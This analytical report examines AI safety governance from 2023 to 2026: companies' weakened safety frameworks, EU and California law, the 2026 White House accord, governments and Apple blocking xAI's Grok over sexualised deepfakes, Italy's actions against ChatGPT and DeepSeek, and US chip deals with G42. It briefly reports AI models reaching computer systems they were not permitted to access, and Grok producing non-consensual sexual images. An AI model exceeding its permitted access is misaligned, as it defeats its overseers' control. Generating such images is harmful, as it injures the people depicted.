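The institute's reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, and now plan to release them even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and compute providers who pay for training runs wouldn't accept limits on their returns.

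The companies are probably right that a lone pause would be expensive and might achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made its pledge in 2023, so their existence can't explain why it changed its mind. A promise to pause unless rivals continue is also likely to lapse exactly when a race makes pausing most valuable. Such a promise could still be useful as an offer if each company said it would stop when the others did and they could all check, but the weakened pledges mostly lack a way to check.

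Gallagher accepts much of the companies' account but draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that this is a reason to bind every developer. The retreat was also only partial. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore its pause pledge, but praised the company's framework for its commitments to outside audits.

#### Disputes with no referee

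Even the promises that remain are hard to enforce when the company interprets them itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

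In the same month, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model applied. It then said that it had run additional ones and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

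Gallagher belongs to an organisation that campaigns on this subject, and she presents both cases as failures. OpenAI and Google may have had defensible readings of their own rules. But even if they were right, her point holds that nobody else had the authority to decide that before the models went on sale.

### Commitments with the law behind them

Since 2025, the European Union and California have made safety frameworks a legal duty. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and it places the heaviest safety duties on those with the most capable models. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the developer's model has not yet reached.

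Signing the Code is voluntary, but anyone who sells such a model in the EU has to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in full. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the rules on copyright. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

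California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of compute. METR quotes the law as requiring them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. So a company that ignores its own framework can now be breaking the law.

The prospect of these rules seems to have prompted companies to act where promises alone had not. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared. The timing is especially suggestive for xAI, which met the Seoul deadline with a draft full of placeholders and produced a proper framework in the month that the EU's duties began. Critics had also been attacking xAI for the delay, so the law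 may not be the only cause.

The contrast with Mistral shows how little outsiders can see. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, yet the institute still asked it to publish a full framework. The Code requires signatories to show their framework to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that only regulators can read.

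#### What the penalties are worth

The two laws allow very different fines. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year by early 2026. At that rate the company earns $1 million in less than half an hour, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a model by even a day. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With $20 billion in revenue, a company could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission's power to impose these fines began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

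#### Who writes the standard

Both laws also let developers write much of the framework themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had supported the law, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with levels of risk but no safeguards that the company must apply when a model reaches them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which no court could enforce, and Anthropic weakened them in February 2026.

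If the law punishes a developer for breaking its own rules but sets few rules itself, the developer's safest legal course is to write rules that are hard to break. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know the best standards. He may well be right about legislators, but a law can leave the technical details open without leaving them to the company it regulates. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A chip supplier or cloud provider would likewise be unwise to make access depend on whether a developer follows its own framework without also checking what the framework requires.

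Legal backing made frameworks more common and somewhat more complete, but the Future of Life Institute found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

### The White House accord of 2026

The next American attempt again relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic alone had reported four such cases, all involving other organisations' systems.

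The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team would check whether this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would then make its own assessment. Finally, a committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

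xAI, the only signatory with a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, joined the accord but had not been part of the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time, although Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. She also cites news reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Laggards may be more willing to join an accord written by one of the companies being asked to improve, but such an accord is unlikely to demand much. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

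Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, but says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. A credible threat of legislation could give companies a reason to comply, as sanctions bills in Congress seem to have persuaded American companies to sign the Sullivan Principles. But Trump weakened the threat the day he signed the accord by promising never to "stifle" the technology's growth. His adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a finished achievement, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

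The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed on one with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
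| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These dates correct one of the main faults Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which was that the public had no way to check progress. In January, outsiders can check whether each company has an auditor, just as they could check in February 2025 whether it had a framework. The Seoul experience suggests that most companies will meet such a simple deadline. The last commitment is less firm, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting by then.

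How much the auditors can achieve will depend on what they have to check. The minimum standards are internal and aren't due until a month after the auditors start, so a company could write standards it already meets. The timetable also sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had finished reviewing its models.

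## What happened when chatbots were blocked or threatened with removal?

In January 2026, three governments blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, and Apple privately threatened to remove it from the App Store. xAI therefore risked losing users, whereas a developer that breaks a voluntary pledge risks little more than criticism. The governments and Apple relented once xAI had made or promised changes, so the episode is a good test of what conditional exclusion can get from a developer with weak safety practices.

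### The three blocks

In the summer of 2025, xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. That winter, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, used Grok to digitally undress people in photographs, including children. According to Dataconomy, analyses by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from late December and January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

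Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI official notices on 3 and 8 January (The Vibes, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, 2026). The companies replied by pointing to their tools for users to report harmful content, which the MCMC considered insufficient (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). xAI also limited image generation on X to paying users, but critics said this did little.

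Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes this as the first time a state had acted directly against the platform. Malaysia followed the next day and said Grok would stay blocked until the companies put effective safeguards in place. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X.

X announced new limits on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) explains that they were meant to stop Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also promised to prevent users from generating any such images where they are illegal. The Philippines still blocked Grok two days later.

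| Country | Blocked Grok | Decided to restore it | What the government relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 31 January | A written commitment from X, with checks to follow |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | A meeting with X and its "initial assurances" |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | A pledge from xAI and the government's own review |

Reports give different restoration dates for two of the countries, mainly because the decision to restore access came before users got it back. In the Philippines, Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reported on 21 January that the cybercrime agency would lift the ban but had yet to meet on the terms and timing. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) appeared on 23 January. Darang's *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions* (2026) gives the government's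 date for lifting the ban as 21 January, though some users may have waited another day or two.

Many reports give Indonesia's date as 1 February, when news agencies saw the ministry's statement, but Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to 31 January. The ministry was still processing Grok's return at that point. The blocks therefore lasted about five days in the Philippines, twelve in Malaysia and three weeks in Indonesia.

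#### What the governments got

The Philippines got the broadest promise. Renato Paraiso, an official at the cybercrime agency, said xAI had contacted the agency to say that Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation". He later said the agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied. In Malaysia, The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reported that X's representatives had assured the communications minister that people could not misuse the app to make sexual content.

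Malaysia didn't say what measures X had taken, and the Philippines described them only in general terms. That made it hard for outsiders to check whether xAI was doing what it had promised.

Indonesia waited longest to restore access to Grok and kept the most leverage. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter policy enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". He said the ministry would keep checking the measures and would block Grok again if it found violations. Indonesia can withdraw Grok's access as easily after restoring it as before, unlike the European Union, which lost most of its leverage over Hungary by admitting it.

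### Apple's private threat

xAI can't easily replace Apple's App Store, which is the main way to get an app onto an iPhone. Three US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the images. Apple and Google had claimed in court that their stores were safer than letting people download apps directly. The senators appealed to Apple's interests by arguing, in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, that doing nothing would undermine this claim.

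Apple said little in public, but on 30 January it sent the senators a letter explaining what it had done. NBC News later obtained the letter, and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes it and summarises NBC's report.

Apple had found that X and Grok broke its rules and had told their developers to write a plan for better content moderation. xAI submitted an update to Grok, which Apple rejected because the changes didn't go far enough. The developers then sent revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version after more changes. TNW's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* says a second submission passed, but the letter implies that Apple rejected two versions of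 Grok before approving one.

Apple's threat was believable. The senators complained that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, so xAI knew that Apple was willing to remove apps. Apple also made clear that an acceptable update would keep Grok in the store. Schelling thought every threat needs this kind of assurance.

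The public learned of the threat only because senators had asked questions and NBC obtained Apple's answer. Otherwise, it would have been another successful threat missing from the public record. But Apple gave this account to senators who had just accused it of inaction, so it had good reason to present itself as firm.

### Which pressure worked?

xAI faced so many demands at once that nobody can say for certain which of them changed its behaviour. The Philippine block can't have caused the limits of 14 January, because it came afterwards. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came only a few days earlier, but so did Ofcom's investigation, which could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. Apple's letter, as quoted, gives no dates for the individual rejections. 9to5Mac and TNW both suggest that Apple's threat helps explain the confusing series of limits xAI announced in January.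 This is plausible, but it is an inference.

Malaysia is the closest case to a before-and-after comparison. When the MCMC sent notices without a penalty, the companies referred it to their reporting tools. After it blocked Grok, X sent representatives to a meeting and promised safeguards. The block may not fully explain the change, because X had announced its wider limits in between and could offer Malaysia something it had already decided to do.

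Apple's threat probably did the most to change the Grok app. Apple inspected revised versions and rejected inadequate ones, whereas the governments relied mainly on promises, except in the Philippine review. xAI had to change Grok further after Apple was satisfied with X, which suggests that the limits on X alone would not have been enough.

A national block also gives a developer a reason to fix its product only in that country. X, for example, promised stricter limits where the images were illegal. Apple distributes Grok in many countries, so its approval decisions could influence what the app does even where governments never complained. A government that wants a developer to change its conduct everywhere may therefore do better to persuade an app store to act than to impose its own block.

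To meet these demands, xAI only had to restrict one feature that rival companies had never offered in this form, and in return it kept access to several countries and the App Store. In terms of the compliance inequality, the value of access was high and the burden of complying was low. Pressure that worked here could easily fail if it demanded a larger sacrifice, such as delaying a new model until outsiders had tested it.

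### Did the fix hold?

After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. In many cases the reporters had told it that the person did not consent. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every such request.

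The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance. Grok's public account on X had improved more clearly and no longer produced images in such large numbers. This fits Apple's finding that X had been fixed before Grok.

The Reuters tests don't prove that xAI broke its promises to the three governments, because the reporters were in other countries, where X's strictest limits may not have applied, and they did not ask for full nudity. The results are more awkward for Apple, whose letter saying that Grok had "substantially improved" was dated only two days after the second round of tests. Either xAI made a large improvement in those two days or Apple was willing to accept a chatbot that still did things that rival chatbots refused to do. An app store is also poorly placed to police a chatbot, because the developer can change the chatbot's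 behavior from its own servers without submitting a new version of the app.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it examined in mid-January. This is weaker evidence of failure, since a sexual image doesn't necessarily show a real person.

Later checks suggest that xAI greatly reduced the problem but did not end it. In its story about Apple's letter, NBC also reported finding dozens of sexualised images of people who had not consented, all from the previous month, though far fewer than in January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of such images of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website.

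#### A narrow repair

There is little sign that the episode made xAI more careful in general. The company ranked fourth in the AI Safety Index before the scandal and seventh in the next edition, in July 2026. Part of that fall reflects the scandal, but the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

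xAI mostly did what the governments and Apple had asked, which was to restrict a particular kind of image. They don't appear to have asked for a larger safety team, outside testing or a better way of deciding when to release a feature. A demand for visible changes to a product is easier to enforce, but it may leave alone the practices that caused the problem. A sender could ask for both by making a block's end depend on a fix, and continued access depend on regular outside testing.

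#### The slower regulators

Regulators with the power to impose large fines moved much more slowly than those that blocked Grok. Ofcom called X's limits "a welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation. It had not reached a finding by 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not announced a decision by early December.

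Ofcom got one quick result. It found that some X accounts could view age-restricted pornography without proof that the user was an adult, and told the company, which fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of its investigation, while reserving the right to return to it. This was a small example of conditional engagement, in which a specific complaint and a prompt fix led to less scrutiny.

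The wider EU rules did less to prevent the scandal. Large platforms have to assess the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was part of X's service or closely tied to it. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026. She questions whether new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

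Courts may apply more lasting pressure, because a court order would be harder for xAI to abandon than commitments made in a letter to a ministry. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors before its stock market listing that the legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million, according to Clubic. A company that expects to pay that much has some reason to prevent another scandal, whether or not any country blocks its chatbot.

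### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

On 30 March 2023, nearly three years before Grok was blocked, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that nothing kept young children off ChatGPT. In response, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users.

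The order attracted plenty of criticism. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called it rushed and thinly reasoned, and thought it missed the main questions AI raises for data protection law. Those complaints may have been fair, but the Garante became more precise after talking to OpenAI. Within two weeks it had set the five conditions covered in QuiFinanza's *ChatGpt, le condizioni del Garante della Privacy* (2023). OpenAI had to

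- explain how it used people's data
- choose a valid legal basis for doing so
- let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected or deleted
- check users' ages
- run a publicity campaign telling Italians about their rights.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the main deadline. OpenAI had published clearer privacy information, created a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante let the service resume before OpenAI had done everything on its list. OpenAI still had to build a proper age-checking system and run the publicity campaign.

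DeepSeek responded very differently. In late January 2025, just after its chatbot had become popular around the world, the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator found this answer wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores.

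#### Why OpenAI negotiated and DeepSeek didn't

OpenAI had more to lose from a block in Italy than DeepSeek did. It was selling subscriptions there, and other European regulators were considering whether to follow the Garante's example. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so Italian users brought it little direct revenue. DeepSeek had also published its models for anyone to download, so other companies could offer them in Italy even if the app was blocked.

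The Garante also gave OpenAI a clear list of conditions for ending the block. It sent DeepSeek questions, then an order with no comparable list. But OpenAI got its list only after it agreed to talk, and a regulator can't easily negotiate precise terms with a company that denies the regulator's authority.

DeepSeek has cooperated with some foreign regulators. South Korea's data protection regulator suspended new downloads of the company's app in February 2025. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores in late April. DeepSeek also cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which began investigating in June 2025 whether the company gave users enough warning that its answers could be false. DeepSeek offered clearer warnings, and the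 authority accepted them and closed the case in January 2026.

DeepSeek may have treated these demands differently because one required a larger concession than the other. A better warning takes little work to write and commits the company to little else. Accepting the Garante's order would have meant conceding that European data protection law applied to DeepSeek, and regulators in every other EU country could then have made the same demands, including over the data it stored in China. Drezner's point about future conflict therefore applies here too.

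## What did the United States obtain for chips in the Gulf?

Italy and Malaysia could only cut a chatbot off from their own users, but the United States controls the export of the most advanced AI chips, which are much harder for a developer to replace than those users. Its clearest attempt to trade chips for better conduct involved G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

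G42 is an awkward example of a laggard because its models are not among the most capable. It built Jais, a well-known Arabic language model, but people in the local technology industry told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that Emirati models performed poorly compared with American ones. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* also shows that American officials worried mainly about the company's ties to China.

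### The bargain of 2024

G42's chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. The company used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology group under American sanctions, and owned stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) notes that G42 had also faced allegations of spying through a mobile app.

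In late 2023, soon after the New York Times reported on these ties, G42 said it was cutting them. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Chinese hardware from its data centres. One of its representatives told CSIS that the hardware was worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value.

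In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement, which they had developed in close consultation with both governments. It committed them to the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI".

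*The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, later welcomed the deal because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft. As the last step, the US government allowed Microsoft to send advanced chips to its own facility in the UAE, on condition that Microsoft kept out China, Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions, Nover (2024) reported in December.

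This sequence protected the United States. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment before any of these chips arrived, and the first licence went to an American company that the government could hold responsible.

### Security, alignment or safety?

The known terms fall into three groups: protecting the technology, aligning G42 with Washington, and making its use of AI safer. Some come from G42's own account or from news reports that CSIS cites.

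| Condition or undertaking | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Data-centre security, including over 100 controls from a US government standard that G42 adopted voluntarily | Security |
| Inspections, record-keeping and reports of any breach to the Commerce Department | Security |
| No access for China, its officials or people under sanctions | Security |
| Checks on customers, especially those training frontier models | Security, with some safety value |
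| Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries | Security |
| Removal of Huawei and other Chinese hardware | Alignment with Washington, and security |
| Sale of stakes in Chinese companies | Alignment with Washington |
| Use of Microsoft's cloud, and a board seat for its president | Alignment with Washington |
| No use of Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance | AI safety, broadly defined |
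| Responsible development and deployment of AI | AI safety |

Only two of the ten conditions are mainly about safety, and one of those is very vague. Counting conditions is a crude measure, and Microsoft has not published the assurance agreement, which may contain more. But nothing public suggests that G42 had to test its models for dangerous capabilities or hold back a model that failed.

The ban on surveillance could still matter a great deal. CSIS cites reports that the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter spent years hacking and monitoring journalists and activists, and that G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. Good security also helps safety, because anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Even so, the United States mostly asked for and obtained distance from China.

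### G42's safety framework

G42 published a policy on dangerous capabilities, its frontier safety framework, on 6 February 2025. G42 says it developed the framework with METR and SaferAI, two nonprofits that work on AI risk.

G42's framework initially sets thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model would cross the biological threshold if, for instance, it helped someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon. G42 also mentioned thresholds for autonomous decision-making in its announcement, but the framework's initial list does not include them. The company promised extra safeguards or limits on deployment as a model approached a threshold, along with yearly outside reviews and a transparency report.

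G42's framework is one of only six, out of twelve that METR checked, to include all nine elements common in such policies, such as conditions for halting development. The other five belong to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, a framework can include an element without addressing it well, and G42's covers fewer dangers than most. For example, it has no threshold for models that automate AI research.

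The Seoul commitments probably explain the timing of G42's AI safety framework. G42 signed them in May 2024 and published the framework just before their deadline. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) calls the framework a culmination of that pledge.

The chip bargain may have given G42 another motive to publish a framework, since it was trying to convince American officials that it could be trusted. The UAE's other signatory, the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute, also builds language models but had not published a framework by December 2025. Microsoft, which has a seat on G42's board, published its own at about the same time as G42. This is only weak evidence, because two Emirati organisations are too few for a useful comparison.

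### Approving buyers in advance

Meanwhile, in autumn 2024, the Commerce Department had opened its Validated End User programme to foreign data centres to make supplying them more predictable. A data-centre operator applies once, giving details of its security, customers and suppliers. If officials approve the operator, exporters can send it chips without seeking a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator reports to the department and allows inspections, and the department can withdraw its approval.

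This is conditional engagement with a clear procedure, and Emirati officials told CSIS it was a promising step. One complained that American export rules were clear about individual companies but not about countries, so the UAE was reluctant to distance itself further from China until it knew what would earn it better treatment. O'Sullivan and Haass made a similar point about sanctions, arguing that the law should list what the target must do.

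In January 2025 the Biden administration built on the programme with its AI Diffusion Rule. American companies such as Microsoft could have qualified for a single approval covering data centres around the world, while Emirati companies would have needed one for each country and faced tighter caps. According to *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2027.

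The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The Trump administration's deals

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and reached a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Humain, a new state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia, was to start with 18,000.

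Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. But the administration was reportedly thinking of letting G42 alone have the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027, which could be enough for the world's largest AI training cluster. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested conditions including cutting ownership ties with China, limiting Chinese customers' remote use of the chips, and reporting regularly on where the chips were. Their main security conditions didn't include testing models for dangerous capabilities.

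Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported in October that the first licences had gone to companies other than G42, which was insisting it could safely own the most advanced chips. The following month, the Commerce Department approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain and required them to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publicise those requirements. G42 said that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and that it had approval under the department's guidelines.

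#### Chips without a licence

In July 2026 the department stopped requiring licences for approved buyers in the UAE. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies. It also moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries, mainly NATO members and other allies. According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), the UAE is the only member of the group that doesn't belong to the international export-control regimes.

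The department's reasons were mostly military and commercial. It praised the UAE's help against Iran and cited Emirati investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The UAE's efforts to protect American technology were also a factor, since it credited the country with effective export controls. The department did not mention whether Emirati companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities.

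One of the eight American companies on the list is xAI, which received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index that same month. Despite having one of the weakest safety records, xAI got the same access as its more careful competitors. The department could have made outside testing a condition of licence-free chips if it had wanted to improve xAI's safety practices. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the department will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record" along with American security and foreign policy interests.

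Under a new condition, G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The rule doesn't define that term. Within days, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. If the deadline prompted this, the United States had enough leverage to influence who owns a foreign AI company.

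#### Closing a gap

The July rule still did not settle who could use the chips remotely. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* warned that China might get around American controls by renting computing power in the Middle East.

In November, the department began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The requirement should also apply to G42, because its July approval doesn't override the controls on how buyers use the chips.

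| Date | Buyers | Main terms known to the public |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Microsoft's facility in the UAE | No access for China, its officials or people under sanctions |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements, without published details |
| July 2026 | Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed, but G42 and Core42 must become American or reapply |
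| November 2026 | Data centres worldwide | Licence needed if they provide significant compute to Chinese companies |

The United States first loosened its conditions on who could own the chips, then tightened those on Chinese customers. None of the published changes added a requirement on AI safety.

### What is known about compliance

Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from people with an interest in the deals. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed from G42's facilities. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (April 2026) quoted a State Department statement that acknowledged G42's progress and called its compliance system "already operational". The department had an interest in defending its agreement with the UAE, but it was also better placed than outsiders to know whether G42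 was complying.

The CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft, and its security seemed consistent with normal commercial practice. They couldn't fully verify G42's claims and doubted that commercial security would stop a determined government. The UAE paid for travel and accommodation for some members of the delegation but had no say in the report.

Some of the separation from China looks superficial. G42's Chinese investments reportedly moved to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The telecoms group e&, also state-owned, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. It owned 40% of the firm that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. G42 may have done exactly what it promised while the state behind it maintained many of the same relationships. An owner that controls several companies can easily get around a condition that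 covers only one of them.

Compliance has also been expensive. A G42 executive told CSIS that the cost of the controls was driving customers to competitors that had no such controls, and asked the United States to apply the same standards to companies everywhere. This cost is the c in the compliance inequality, and it rises when a developer's rivals don't have to meet the same conditions.

### Does the leverage last?

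The best argument that access gives the United States lasting leverage is that the UAE will need many more chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that AI chips last only three to five years, so the United States can threaten to refuse replacements. The UAE will also need chips to expand. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi should start operating that year. That is 4% of the total, so most of the campus's chips have yet to arrive.

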